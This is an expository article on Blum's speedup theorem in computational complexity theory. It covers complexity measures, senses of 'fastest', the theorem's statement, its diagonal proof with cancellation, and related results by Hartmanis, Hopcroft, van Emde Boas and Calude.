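# Blum's speedup theorem and the limits of claims to a fastest algorithm

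## Programs, running time and the meaning of "fastest"

Blum's speedup theorem, which Manuel Blum published in 1967, is a result in computational complexity theory, the study of how much time, memory or other resources computations need. It shows that some computable functions have no fastest program, because for every program that computes such a function there is another that is much faster. Leonid Levin and Marcus Hutter nevertheless constructed algorithms that are, in a sense they made precise, as fast as any other for the same task. Whether these results conflict depends on what one means by a program, by its resource use and above all by "fastest".

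A function here assigns to each whole number n a whole number f(n). A program is a finite list of instructions for getting from n to f(n). For example, one program finds the sum of the numbers from 1 to n by adding them one at a time, and another multiplies n by n + 1 and halves the result. Both compute the same function, but the second is far faster for large n. A function is total computable if some program halts on every input n and outputs f(n).

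Every computable function has more than one program, because adding instructions that never run makes a program longer without changing what it computes. Turing (1936), in *On computable numbers, with an application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, gave an early example. His machines read and write symbols on a tape, one square at a time, under a finite table of rules. He encoded each table as a whole number by writing it in an alphabet of seven signs and replacing the signs with the digits 1 to 7. The machine that prints 010101... gets a number of 47 digits, and Turing obtained a second, longer number for the same sequence by adding a rule that the machine never uses. These machines can be thought of as ordinary programs, since Arora and Barak (2007), in *Computational Complexity*, treat the Turing machine as equivalent to any modern programming language, except that its memory has no limit.

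All programs can be put in a single fixed list. A program's number in that list is its index, and every computable function has infinitely many indices. The list includes programs that run forever on some or all inputs.

Turing went on to describe a universal machine, which takes the description of any machine M and computes whatever M computes. A programmer would now call it an interpreter. A universal program can also run program i on input n for at most m steps and then stop. A program can therefore always determine whether program i halts on input n within m steps.

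Without the limit on steps, no general method exists for deciding whether a program halts. Suppose a program H correctly determined, for every i and n, whether program i halts on input n. One could then use H to build another program, D. On input n, D uses H to find out whether program n halts on input n, then loops forever if the answer is yes and halts if the answer is no. Since D is itself a program, it has an index d. On input d, D halts exactly when H answers that it doesn't. This contradicts the assumption that H is always correct, so H cannot exist.

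Logicians call this kind of argument diagonalisation. In an infinite table with a row for each program and a column for each input, D behaves differently from program 1 on input 1, from program 2 on input 2, and so on down the diagonal. D therefore cannot be any row of the table, although the table has a row for every program. Turing's own result was that no general process can determine which numbers belong to machines that go on printing digits for ever.

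Diagonalisation with a time limit on each run produces functions that a program can compute, but only slowly. Hartmanis and Hopcroft, in *An Overview of the Theory of Computational Complexity* (1971), start with any computable time limit t(n), however generous, and a list in which every program appears infinitely often. To define f(n), they run the nth program in the list on input n for t(n) steps. If it finishes, f(n) is its answer plus one, and otherwise f(n) is 0. Every run has a time limit, so f is total computable. If a program computed f within t(n) steps on all large inputs, it would appear in the list at some large n, and its answer on input n would differ from f(n). Every program for f therefore takes more than t(n) steps on infinitely many inputs. With a more careful version of this argument, Hartmanis and Hopcroft obtain a function whose only values are 0 and 1 and for which every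 program takes more than t(n) steps on all but finitely many inputs.

### Counting the cost

Let Tᵢ(n) be the amount of a resource that program i uses on input n. The most familiar resource is time, measured as the number of basic operations the program performs before it halts. Textbooks often take the worst case over all inputs of a given length, but Blum's theory measures each input separately.

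Blum, as a graduate student, wanted to study cost without tying himself to a particular machine, according to *Favorite Theorems* (2005), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. He asked only two things of a complexity measure:

1. Tᵢ(n) has a value exactly when program i halts on input n.
2. Some program can decide, for any i, n and m, whether Tᵢ(n) = m.

Running time satisfies both of Blum's conditions for a complexity measure. A program that halts does so after a definite number of steps, and a program that never halts has no running time. We can decide whether the running time is exactly m by running the program for m steps and checking whether it halts on the last one.

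Memory needs a little more care, because a program can loop forever within a few tape squares. Memory cost must therefore be defined only for runs that halt. A test for a cost of exactly m squares must also handle programs that never halt. It can do so because a machine with q internal states and s tape symbols has at most q × m × sᵐ configurations while it stays within m squares. If it runs for more steps than that without halting or leaving those squares, it has repeated a configuration and will loop forever, so the test always ends. Hartmanis and Hopcroft avoid the problem by altering their machines so that none can cycle on a finite stretch of tape.

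A cost that is 0 for every run that halts and undefined for every other run meets the requirement about halting. It fails the requirement that a program can check the cost, because checking whether the cost is 0 would decide whether the run halts. A cost of 0 for all runs, halting or not, can be checked but fails the requirement about halting.

The axioms admit some odd measures, such as the square of running time, but they still support a good deal of theory. In particular, for any two measures that satisfy them, a computable function converts a program's complexity in one into an upper bound on its complexity in the other, on all but finitely many inputs. Hartmanis and Hopcroft add that this means little in practice, because the function may be arbitrarily large. This is not a serious drawback for Blum's theorem, which concerns arbitrarily large speedups.

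### Senses of "fastest"

Comparing the speed of programs on a single input is not useful, because for any n there is a program that has f(n) written into it, prints it when the input is n, and uses some slower method otherwise. A finite range of inputs has much the same problem. For all inputs up to a million, a program can look up the answer in a stored table, and a program that calculates the answer is usually slower unless the calculation is easy. Somebody has to fill in the table first, and the program is at least as long as its table. Hartmanis and Stearns (1965) used the same device in *On the Computational Complexity of Algorithms*. If two sequences of digits differ in only finitely many places, a machine for one becomes an equally fast machine for the other once its builder puts the changed digits into its finite memory.

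Requiring a program to be fastest on every input would thus be too strict, because anyone can make a slower program the faster one on some finite set of inputs by adding a table of answers. The theory instead compares programs almost everywhere, meaning on all but finitely many inputs. A program with running time S(n) is faster almost everywhere than one with running time T(n) if S(n) < T(n) for all n beyond some point.

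Van Emde Boas (1975), in *Ten Years of Speedup*, reports the objection that a program which becomes faster only on inputs beyond 10¹⁰⁰⁰ is worthless for practical computing. Hartmanis and Hopcroft largely concede this, since someone with a real program usually wants its value on one input or over a finite range. The objection is right about practice, but it doesn't provide a better definition of "fastest", because the fastest program on a finite range just looks up answers in a table, and we learn nothing about the function from that.

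Sometimes neither of two programs is faster almost everywhere, as when one is faster on all even numbers and the other on all odd numbers. Hartmanis and Stearns combine such a pair by running both programs at once and printing whichever answer comes first. On their multitape machines, the combined program takes only as long as the faster of the two on each input.

A looser standard is to be optimal up to a constant factor. A program with running time T meets it if, for every program that computes the same function, with running time S, there is a number c such that T(n) ≤ c × S(n) almost everywhere. Here c may depend on the other program but not on the input. One reason to ignore constant factors is that they depend on what counts as a basic operation. Arora and Barak give the example of addition, which takes about three times as many operations when the basic operation adds binary digits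 as when it adds decimal digits.

Hartmanis and Stearns supplied a stronger reason, now known as the linear speedup theorem. They showed that if a Turing machine with several tapes prints the first n digits of a sequence within T(n) steps, then for any computable positive number k another machine does it within k × T(n) steps, rounded up. It is enough to show how to halve the time, because the construction can be repeated. The machine's next two moves depend only on its internal state, the symbols under its heads and the symbols next to those. A new machine can pack two squares of an old tape into one square, as a single symbol from a larger alphabet, and keep a few nearby symbols in its control unit. It then always has the information it needs to do in one move what the old machine did in two. Repeating the construction cuts the time to a quarter, then an eighth, but the alphabet grows from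 two symbols to 4, then 16, then 256.

A machine that receives its input on a tape needs about 2n extra steps to copy the input into the packed form, where n is the input's length. Packing saves time only if the running time grows faster than n.

The new machine uses the same method of calculation with bigger symbols, much as a processor with longer words gets through more at each step. Taken literally, then, "fastest" already fails on Turing machines, because any program whose running time grows faster than the length of its input has an equivalent that is twice as fast. Van Emde Boas concludes that a sensible definition of optimality has to allow for linear factors.

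His own definition allows more overhead, given by a function r that is fixed in advance and turns one cost into a larger one, such as r(x) = x² or r(x) = 2ˣ. A program of cost T is r-optimal if every rival of cost S satisfies T ≤ r(S) almost everywhere. With r(x) = 10x, no rival may be more than ten times faster. With r(x) = 2ˣ, the program may take 2¹⁰⁰ steps where a rival takes 100 and still count as optimal. The same r applies to every rival, whereas the constant c could change from one rival to the next. Even so, r-optimality is the weaker demand whenever r outgrows every multiple of x and costs grow without limit, because r(S) then eventually exceeds c × S for any c. Van Emde Boas observes that, by this standard, it makes sense to call a program optimal if it sorts x numbers in time proportional to x log x. Blum proved that, for every computable r, some computable function has no r-optimal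 program.

### Proofs about programs

Hutter's algorithm searches for proofs that two programs compute the same function, so it depends on what can be proved. A formal system consists of axioms and rules of inference explicit enough that a program can check whether a given text is a correct proof. A program can therefore list everything the system proves by checking all texts in order of length. Set theory with its standard axioms is one such system, and it is more than sufficient for ordinary mathematics. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. It is sound for a given kind of statement if every statement of that kind that it proves is true. Soundness is the stronger property, since a consistent system can still prove that a certain program halts when in fact it runs for ever.

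Kurt Gödel's two incompleteness theorems show that any consistent formal system containing a certain amount of elementary arithmetic has statements in its language that it can neither prove nor refute, and that it cannot prove its own consistency (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*).

The halting problem shows why such gaps must occur. If a sound system could prove, for every program i and input n, either that i halts on n or that it does not, a program could solve the halting problem by listing theorems until it found the relevant one. No program can solve the halting problem, so every sound system leaves some of these questions open. If the system has enough arithmetic to describe a run step by step, the open cases all concern runs that never halt, because the steps of a halting run can be turned into a proof that it halts. Each gap is relative to a particular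 system. Adding the missing statement as an axiom makes it provable, but the enlarged system has gaps of its own.

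## What the speedup theorem says

Blum's speedup theorem is as follows:

*For every computable function r there is a total computable function f such that every program for f, of cost T, has a rival program for f whose cost S satisfies r(S(n)) ≤ T(n) for all but finitely many n.*

A function f with this property has r-speedup, which is stronger than having no r-optimal program. A program for f fails to be r-optimal if another program for f beats it by more than r on infinitely many inputs, whereas r-speedup requires that, for every program for f, another beats it by r on all but finitely many inputs.

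The choice of the margin r comes first, and r can be any computable function, however fast it grows. The function f may depend on r, but once f is fixed, every program for it must have another that is faster by that margin. The faster program may depend on the original program, and the input from which it is faster may depend on both.

No total computable function has r-speedup for every r. *Recursive Baire Classification and Speedable Functions* (Calude, Istrate and Zimand, 1992) gives a short argument for this, using margins r(n, m) that may depend on the input n as well as on the rival's cost m. Blum's theorem holds for these margins too. Take any program for f, of cost T, and let r(n, m) = T(n) + 1 for every m. This r is computable, because one can find T(n) by testing the costs 0, 1, 2 and so on. A rival that was faster by this margin would need T(n) + 1 ≤ T(n), which is impossible.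 Blum's theorem does supply a different function that has speedup by this margin.

### Exponential speedup, repeated

Hartmanis and Hopcroft take r(m) = 2ᵐ as their example. If a program for f has complexity T, then another program for f has complexity S with 2^S ≤ T, so S is at most log T, with logarithms to base 2. The theorem also applies to this second program, so a third has complexity at most log log T, a fourth at most log log log T, and so on without end.

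An endless sequence of speedups seems impossible, because step counts are whole numbers and cannot keep falling forever. Suppose the first program takes 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ steps, a number with 19,729 digits, on some input n. If all the speedups held on this input, the second program would take at most 65,536 steps, and the ones after it at most 16, 4, 2, 1 and 0, after which no further speedup would be possible.

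The theorem avoids the contradiction because each speedup may fail on finitely many inputs. Each program in the chain beats the one before it only from some input onwards, and these starting points grow without bound. On any single input, only finitely many speedups in a row can hold. Without these exceptions, the theorem would be false even for a margin as small as r(m) = m + 1.

The chain also shows how hard f must be to compute. If every program has complexity at least n on input n, as van Emde Boas assumes, then the second program does too, so the first has complexity at least 2ⁿ almost everywhere. Applying the same reasoning to the third program raises the bound on the first to 2^(2ⁿ), which has 155 digits at n = 9, and each further program adds another exponential. T therefore eventually exceeds every tower of exponentials of fixed height, and so do log T and log log T. The same is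 true of the complexity of every program for f, including the faster ones.

Smaller speedups can occur at much shorter running times. Van Emde Boas reports a result of Schnorr and Stumpf that, for functions undefined on some inputs, even a Turing machine whose running time is only slightly larger than log n can sometimes be sped up by more than a constant factor.

Meyer and Fischer strengthened the theorem in another direction, by letting the size of the speedup depend on the more efficient program's whole complexity function. For example, they obtained functions for which every program of complexity T has a more efficient one of complexity S, with S(S(n)) ≤ T(n) for all but finitely many n. If S(n) = 2ⁿ, then T(n) must be at least 2^(2ⁿ), and the gap is larger when S grows faster. Results of this kind are called operator speedup theorems.

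### Functions without a complexity of their own

The complexity of a problem often means the running time of the fastest program for it, perhaps up to a constant factor. A function with exponential speedup has no complexity in this sense, because for any program that computes it in time T, another runs in time log T, a third in time log log T, and so on without end.

One can still ask whether a particular bound is enough to compute f. Hartmanis and Hopcroft respond to the theorem by grouping functions into complexity classes. The class for a bound t contains every function that some program computes with complexity at most t(n) for all but finitely many n. For any t, f either belongs to this class or does not, even though no program for f has the least possible complexity.

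Van Emde Boas describes such a function by an infinite sequence of bounds rather than a single best cost, with each bound much lower than the one before. For each bound, some program for f stays below it, and every program for f costs more than some later bound.

A reader's comment on *Favorite Theorems* compares functions that have no fastest program to non-measurable sets, which are sets of real numbers that can't consistently be assigned a length. The comparison is fair in that such a function has no optimal running time, just as the set has no length. But proofs that non-measurable sets exist normally use the axiom of choice and give no way to construct one, whereas a program computes f.

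### Why the choice of measure does not matter

The theorem holds for time, memory and every other measure that satisfies Blum's axioms, because a computable function can convert a program's complexity in one measure into a bound on its complexity in another.

To construct the conversion for an input n and a cost m, Hartmanis and Hopcroft take the first n programs in the list and select those that cost exactly m on input n in at least one of the two measures. Blum's second axiom makes it possible to check this. Each selected program halts on n, so it has a cost in both measures, and the bound is the largest of these costs. A program is among the first n once n reaches its index, so the bound is correct for it on all but finitely many inputs.

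Suppose now that we have proved the theorem for memory and want exponential speedup in time. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that neither cost of a program is ever more than the square of the other. (The true conversion is much worse, but the argument is the same.) Choose f so that its memory cost has speedup by the larger margin (2^(m²))². Take any program for f, with memory A and time T, and let B and S be the memory and time of its rival. Then S ≤ B² and A ≤ T², so

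(2^S)² ≤ (2^(B²))² ≤ A ≤ T² almost everywhere,

and taking square roots gives 2^S ≤ T. The theorem allows any computable margin, so one can always choose a margin large enough to cover the conversion.

Calude and colleagues point out, however, that for a fixed margin, the set of functions with speedup depends on the measure. One can even construct a measure in which infinitely many of these functions have zero complexity.

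Hartmanis and Hopcroft illustrate the theorem with two computers that can each run any program. The first has a very rich set of operations and performs (10^(10^10))! of them per second, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. The second has only a few of these operations and performs one every hundred years.

Running time in seconds on either computer is a complexity measure, so some computable function h gives an upper bound on a program's time on the slow computer in terms of its time on the fast one. Suppose r is larger than h and f has r-speedup on the fast computer. Then for any program that computes f on the fast computer in time T, there is a second program that takes time S on the same computer, with r(S) ≤ T on all sufficiently large inputs. On the slow computer, the second program takes at most h(S) < r(S) ≤ T. The slow computer running the second program therefore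 finishes before the fast computer running the first on all sufficiently large inputs.

The owner of the fast computer can install the rival program too and regain a large lead. But another program lets the slow computer overtake it again, and so on indefinitely. For f, changing the program can always gain more than changing the computer, but no general procedure finds the better program.

If the two computers differed only in speed, by a constant factor c, then r(m) = 2ᵐ would be a large enough margin, because 2^S is greater than c × S once S is large enough. With the speeds in this example, though, S would have to exceed 10^(10^10) seconds on the fast computer, so nobody could ever observe the slow one finish first.

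Hartmanis and Hopcroft also show that there are time limits within which the two computers can compute exactly the same functions. This follows from the gap theorem, which Borodin and Trakhtenbrot proved independently. For any computable margin r, one can find a limit t such that any program that runs within r(t(n)) on all but finitely many inputs also runs within t(n) on all but finitely many inputs. Unlike in the speedup theorem, the slow computer does not need better programs here, because no program has a running time between t(n) and r(t(n)) on more than finitely many inputs.

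### The theorem's place in complexity theory

Blum developed his machine-independent approach in his 1964 MIT doctoral thesis under Marvin Minsky. The speedup theorem appeared in a 1967 paper with the same title, *A Machine-Independent Theory of the Complexity of Recursive Functions*. "Recursive" is the older word for "computable".

Blum's theorem is easy to confuse with the linear speedup theorem, which Hartmanis and Stearns had already called the "speed-up theorem" in 1965. The linear theorem applies to every sequence that Turing machines can compute, but it saves only a constant factor and depends on the type of machine. Blum's theorem applies only to some functions, but it holds for every complexity measure and allows speedup by any computable margin.

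According to *Favorite Theorems*, Blum's paper shaped much of complexity theory in the late 1960s. Van Emde Boas describes speedup as the original main motivation for abstract complexity theory, the study of results that hold for all complexity measures. He compares the theorem's effect on program optimisation to the effect of Gödel's results on the attempt to prove mathematics consistent. No optimiser can turn every program into the fastest equivalent one, because some programs have no fastest equivalent. People still improve optimisers, but with more modest aims.

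Cook and Karp drew attention to the P versus NP problem in 1971. It asks whether every problem whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time can also be solved in polynomial time. *Favorite Theorems* dates the field's move away from abstract complexity to this point. Polynomial time was also largely independent of the choice of machine and much closer to the problems people wanted to solve.

### Functions that do have near-best programs

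Blum's theorem asserts that some functions have speedup. Many others do not, and Blum also proved that some functions cannot be sped up much. Hartmanis and Hopcroft show that every complexity measure has an increasing computable function h such that, for every sufficiently large running time T, some function has a program of cost T and no program of cost S with h(S) < T almost everywhere. They call the program of cost T h-best. This is slightly weaker than being h-optimal, because another program may still be much faster on infinitely many inputs, though not on almost all of them.

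Suppose the diagonalisation uses a time limit t that is itself the running time of some program. The resulting function g can be computed by finding t(n) and then running one program for at most t(n) steps. Finding t(n) takes little more than t(n) steps, because one can run the program that has this running time and count its steps. Some program for g therefore takes at most h(t(n)) steps, where the overhead h depends on the complexity measure and not on t. As with any computable limit, every program for g takes more than t(n) steps on infinitely many inputs, so no program can be faster than this one by more than the overhead almost everywhere.

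This would not work for an arbitrary computable limit t. If t(n) were small but very slow to compute, computing it could take far more than t(n) steps. The running time needed for g would then have a lower bound of t(n) and a much larger upper bound, so speedup could still be possible.

Even when f has speedup, the theorem implies nothing about a fixed finite range of inputs, because other programs may be faster than a given one only on inputs beyond that range.

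### How common speedup is

There are infinitely many functions with speedup and infinitely many without it, and the two infinities have the same size, so counting cannot settle whether functions with speedup are common or rare. Calude (1982), in *Topological Size of Sets of Partial Recursive Functions*, adapted Baire category, a notion of size from topology, to computable functions.

A set of functions is nowhere dense if any finite list of a function's first values can be extended by finitely many more so that no function in the set matches the whole list. A set is meagre if it is the union of a sequence of nowhere dense sets. Meagre sets are small in the sense that one can construct a function outside the set by choosing its values one input at a time, avoiding each nowhere dense set in turn.

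In Calude's version, a program must be able to choose the extra values. Without this condition, any set of computable functions would be meagre, because one could list its members and avoid them one at a time. Calude proved that, under this condition, the set of all computable functions is not meagre but every complexity class is. He left a topological version of the speedup theorem as an open problem.

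Calude, Istrate and Zimand gave a partial answer ten years later. For speedup almost everywhere, they proved only that the functions with r-speedup are not nowhere dense. This adds little to Blum's theorem, because it follows from the existence of such functions and the fact that, in a suitable complexity measure, changing finitely many values of one preserves its speedup. Any non-empty set that allows such changes is not nowhere dense. The primitive recursive functions, which programs can compute using only loops whose length is known before they start, also form such a set, yet Calude had already shown that this set is meagre.

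A weaker kind of speedup requires the rival to be faster only on infinitely many inputs, so it may be slower on the rest. Calude, Istrate and Zimand proved that the functions with this kind of speedup do not form a meagre set. This does not mean that almost all computable functions have it, which would require the functions without it to form a meagre set.

Some summaries of the subject make the stronger claim that almost all computable predicates (functions whose only values are 0 and 1) have speedup in the sense of Baire category. The most likely basis is Calude and Zimand's *Effective category and measure in abstract complexity theory* (1995), which uses an effective version of Baire's category theorem to obtain strong forms of the operator speedup theorem.

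The claim is more plausible for speedup on infinitely many inputs than for speedup almost everywhere. A typical function in Baire's sense agrees with any given computable function on infinitely many long runs of inputs. That includes functions with an h-best program, and a rival is unlikely to be much faster on the runs where the typical function agrees with one of these.

Probability gives another way to measure the size of a set of predicates. A set has measure 0 if tossing a coin to decide a predicate's value on each input has probability 0 of producing a member of the set. As with Baire category, comparing sets of computable predicates requires an effective version. A set has effective measure 0 if a single program that bets on successive values at fair odds can win an unlimited amount against every predicate in the set.

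Ambos-Spies and Kräling (2010), in *Quantitative aspects of speed-up and gap phenomena*, proved that for any computable r and any of Blum's complexity measures, the predicates with r-speedup do not have effective measure 0, which means they are not negligible by that standard. The computable predicates without r-speedup are not negligible either when r grows fast enough.

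## How the theorem is proved

Hartmanis and Hopcroft's 1971 proof constructs the function f for one measure, the number of tape cells a Turing machine uses, and then extends the result to other measures. The proof is a diagonal argument with an extra step called cancellation.

Cancellation also appears in a simpler argument, which constructs a function f whose programs all have complexity above a given limit t(n) on all but finitely many inputs. On each input n, the construction considers the programs with index below n whose complexity on n is at most t(n). It picks the one with the smallest index and makes f(n) differ from that program's output. It then cancels the program, ignoring it on all later inputs, because a program that gives one wrong value does not compute f.

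Without cancellation, program 1 might stay within t(n) on every input, and f would then differ from program 1 repeatedly and perhaps never from any other program. Cancellation prevents this. If a program stays within t(n) on infinitely many inputs, it eventually has the smallest index among the uncancelled programs that do so on the current input, and the construction then makes f differ from it and cancels it. Every program that computes f therefore exceeds t(n) on all but finitely many inputs.

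This argument uses the same limit for all programs, which makes f hard to compute but does not give it speedup. Hartmanis and Hopcroft instead give each program its own limit, with much lower limits for programs further down the list.

### The limits

Let r be the margin by which f should have speedup. Define a function h by

h(1) = 1 and h(n) = r(h(n − 1)) + 1 for n > 1.

For r(m) = 2ᵐ, the first five values of h are 1, 3, 9, 513 and 2⁵¹³ + 1. The last of these has 155 digits, and h(6) is 2 raised to that number, plus 1.

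On input n, program i has the limit h(n − i). Program 1 has the limit h(n − 1), program 2 has h(n − 2), and so on down to program n − 1, which has h(1) = 1. By the definition of h, each program's limit is greater than r applied to the next program's limit. The rest of the proof shows that the complexity of computing f can be reduced from any one of these limits to the next.

The argument needs r to be increasing and at least 2ᵐ. Some machine must also use exactly r(m) cells on input m, so that a program can mark off the space a limit allows without exceeding it. If r lacks these properties, we can replace it with a larger function that has them, such as the number of cells a machine fills when it writes out r(1), ..., r(m) and 2ᵐ in tally marks. A function with speedup by the larger margin also has speedup by r.

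### Constructing f

Let Tᵢ(n) be the number of cells that program i uses on input n. Set f(1) = 0. For each later n, let i be the smallest uncancelled index below n with Tᵢ(n) < h(n − i). If such an i exists, set f(n) to one more than program i's output on input n, and cancel i. Otherwise, set f(n) = 0.

A program can follow this rule by working through the inputs from 1 to n in order to determine which programs the construction has already cancelled. Each test ends because the construction uses only machines that cannot cycle on a finite stretch of tape. The function f is therefore total computable.

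The proof uses only the fact that f(n) differs from the output of the cancelled program. We could instead let f(n) be 1 when that output is 0, and 0 otherwise. The function would still have speedup, even though its only values would be 0 and 1.

Here is a run with r(m) = 2ᵐ. The programs are invented, and real machines with such low numbers would do less.

- Program 1 never halts on any input.
- Program 2 always uses 5 cells and outputs 0.
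- Program 3 always uses 2 cells and outputs 4.
- Program 4 uses n² cells on input n and outputs n.

Suppose that every later program uses more than 100 cells on the inputs shown.

| Input n | Limit of program 1 | Limit of program 2 | Limit of program 3 | Limit of program 4 | Program cancelled | f(n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | – | – | – | none | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | – | – | none | 0 |
| 4 | 9 | 3 | 1 | – | none | 0 |
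| 5 | 513 | 9 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 6 | h(5) | 513 | 9 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 7 | h(6) | h(5) | 513 | 9 | none | 0 |
| 8 | h(7) | h(6) | h(5) | 513 | 4 | 9 |

On input 5, programs 2 and 3 are both below their limits. The construction cancels program 2 because it has the smaller index, and sets f(5) = 0 + 1. Program 3 is still below its limit on input 6, so the construction cancels it and sets f(6) = 4 + 1. Program 4 is above its limit on input 7, where it uses 49 cells and the limit is 9, but below it on input 8, where it uses 64 cells and the limit is 513.

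The construction never cancels program 1, because program 1 never halts. But a program that follows the rule literally still runs program 1 on every input until the run reaches its limit. On input 9 it therefore uses at least h(8) cells, which is roughly a tower of four 2s with 513 at the top.

### Every program for f is expensive

The first half of the proof shows that if program i computes f, then Tᵢ(n) ≥ h(n − i) almost everywhere.

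Only finitely many programs have an index smaller than i, and the construction cancels each of them at most once. Beyond some input n₀, then, it cancels none of them. Suppose that program i uses fewer than h(n − i) cells on some input n greater than both n₀ and i. There are two cases:

1. The construction has already cancelled i on an earlier input. On that input f differs from the output of program i.
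2. It has not yet cancelled i. No uncancelled program with a smaller index can be below its limit on n, because the construction would then cancel a program with index below i after n₀. So i is the smallest index that qualifies, and f(n) is the output of program i plus one.

Either way, program i gives a wrong value for f, which contradicts the assumption that it computes f.

The bound can fail before n₀. In the invented run, program 3 is below its limit on input 5, but the construction makes f differ from another program there. Any given program can be delayed in this way only finitely often.

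### A cheaper program always exists

The second half of the proof shows that for every k, some program computes f with at most h(n − k) cells almost everywhere.

The literal procedure requires a lot of computation because the programs at the top of the list have the highest limits. The construction cancels each of the first k programs at most once, so from some input v onwards it cancels none of them. On those inputs, no uncancelled program among the first k is below its limit, since otherwise the construction would cancel one of them. A program for f can therefore ignore the first k programs from v onwards if it stores the values f(1), ..., f(v − 1) and the list of programs that the construction cancels on inputs before v.

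On an input n below v, the new program prints the stored value. On any other input, it marks off h(n − k) cells and works through the inputs from v to n. For each one, it runs only the uncancelled programs with index greater than k, finds the first that is below its limit, and adds it to the list of cancelled programs. When it reaches n, it has the value f(n).

We still have to check that this fits in h(n − k) cells. The highest limit the new program handles is h(n − k − 1), the limit of program k + 1 on input n. Running another machine takes extra space, but Hartmanis and Hopcroft arrange their list of machines so that this is easy to estimate. Machine i has at most i tape symbols, so the new program can represent each cell of machine i with at most i of its own cells. Each machine also uses more cells than the length of its own description, so a machine whose description is too long for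 its limit can't stay below that limit, and the new program need not run it.

A run of machine i thus takes at most i × h(n − i) cells, which the new program can erase before the next run. Since i is greater than k and less than n, this is less than n × h(n − k − 1). Once n is large, that is far less than h(n − k), which is greater than 2 to the power h(n − k − 1). The list of cancelled programs has fewer than n entries and also fits easily within h(n − k) cells.

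In the invented run, take k = 4. The construction cancels programs 2, 3 and 4 by input 8 and never cancels program 1, so v = 9. The new program stores the values 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 5, 0, 9 and the list 2, 3, 4. On input 9 it runs only programs 5 to 8, whose limits are 513, 9, 3 and 1. None of these runs uses more than 5 × 513 = 2,565 cells, while the literal procedure uses at least h(8).

The new program skips program 1 without a proof that program 1 never halts. Its answers are right because program 1 in fact never halts below its limit. If program 1 instead halted below its limit on input 1000, v would have to be at least 1001 and the table would need at least 1000 values. The correct table exists in either case, although no general procedure can compute it.

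Van Emde Boas points out that the program needs to store only the length of the table, or only the number of skipped programs that the construction ever cancels. In the invented run, that number is 3. A program that stores it can follow the original rule from input 1 until the construction has cancelled three of the first four programs, then ignore the remaining one. This program is short, but on input 9 it must run program 1 on input 8, up to the limit h(7). It becomes efficient only on later inputs, when h(n − 4) has overtaken that fixed amount of computation. The program with the full table is longer but efficient from the start.

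### Putting the two halves together

Take any program i that computes f, and let T be its cost. Choose k = i + 1 in the second half of the proof, and let S be the cost of the resulting program. Almost everywhere,

T(n) ≥ h(n − i) = r(h(n − i − 1)) + 1 > r(h(n − i − 1)) ≥ r(S(n)).

This is speedup by the margin r.

The faster program is in the list, with some index j, and it computes f. It uses at least h(n − j) cells by the first half of the proof and at most h(n − k) by the second half. Both bounds can hold only if j is at least k, so the faster program comes later in the list than the original program, where the limits are lower. The same argument with k = j + 1 gives a third program, which comes later still.

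The bounds h(n − 1), h(n − 2), h(n − 3) and so on thus form what van Emde Boas calls a complexity sequence, an infinite sequence that he uses to describe a function with speedup.

### Why memory is convenient, and how the result reaches time

In the invented example, the program that skips the first four programs may need up to 4,554 runs to find f(100), because it tries every remaining program on each input from 9 to 100. It can reuse the same tape, so its memory use depends on the largest run and not on the number of runs. Its running time would be the total time of all the runs, plus the time to interpret each program and calculate the limits.

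Hartmanis and Hopcroft avoid these sums by proving the theorem for memory and then converting the result to the other measure. Given an increasing function R that converts between the two measures, they construct f with speedup by R(r(R(m))) in memory. The earlier argument, with R in place of squaring, then gives speedup by r in the other measure.

For Turing machines we can use a smaller margin, because time and memory use are closely related. A machine cannot visit more than T + 1 cells in T steps, and the number of possible configurations limits a halting run on B cells to fewer than 2^(B²) steps once B is large enough. A memory margin of 2^(2^(m²)) is therefore enough for exponential speedup in time. However, h then grows even faster. Its first two values are 1 and 5, and the third is 2^(2²⁵) + 1, a number with about ten million digits.

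The same method works for other theorems. An account of *relativized complexity*, the study of programs that can consult an outside source of answers, describes proving a result for one measure, usually memory, and then using the relation between measures to generalise it. It also states that the speedup theorem holds for programs with such a source. So even if programs could look up whether any ordinary program halts, some of the functions they compute would still have no fastest program of this kind.

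### Proofs that use the recursion theorem

Blum's original proof relied on Kleene's recursion theorem. By this theorem, for any computable way of changing programs into programs, some program computes the same function before and after the change. One can therefore write a program that uses its own index to simulate itself or check its own resource use on an input.

The recursion theorem resolves a circularity in the proof. In an arbitrary measure, nobody can say in advance how much of the resource the program that skips the first k programs will use. Hartmanis and Hopcroft prove a "combining lemma", which says that the resource use of a program built from other programs is at most some computable function of the resource use of its parts, on all but finitely many inputs. To get speedup, the limits have to grow faster than this overhead. But the skipping program has to calculate the limits,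 so its resource use includes whatever that calculation requires.

Van Emde Boas solves this in a proof that he describes as having three lines. He uses the running cost of a single auxiliary program as the source of all the limits. If C(n) is the cost of that program on input n, program i has the limit C(n − i). Checking another program against this limit is then not much more expensive than the limit itself. By the combining lemma, there is a function c such that the version of f's program that skips the first k programs costs at most c(C(n − k − 1)) almost everywhere, provided that C is increasing. It is therefore enough to find an auxiliary program with

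C(n) > r(c(C(n − 1))) for every n > 0.

By the recursion theorem, a program can refer to its own cost and output, so any total computable function g has a program whose cost grows as fast as required. The program outputs g(0) on input 0. On a later input n, it checks whether its own cost on n is at most r(c(C(n − 1))), which Blum's second axiom makes decidable. If so, it outputs its own output on n plus one, and otherwise it outputs g(n). The first case can never occur, because a number cannot equal itself plus one. The program therefore computes g, and its cost on every n ≥ 1 exceeds r(c(C(n − 1))).

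His f also differs slightly from Hartmanis and Hopcroft's. On each input, his construction cancels every program that is within its limit and sets f to one more than the largest of their outputs. On input 5 of the invented run, it would cancel programs 2 and 3 together and set f(5) = 5. Since cancelling one program never delays cancelling another, the lower bound for program i holds on every input from i onwards.

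Another advantage of this construction is that whether it cancels a program does not depend on any other program. A program that ignores the first k programs from the start and stores no table can therefore be wrong only on inputs where the construction cancels one of those k programs, so it gives at most k wrong answers. This is pseudo-speedup, where the faster program is correct on all but finitely many inputs. Adding a table of the correct values for the remaining inputs gives real speedup.

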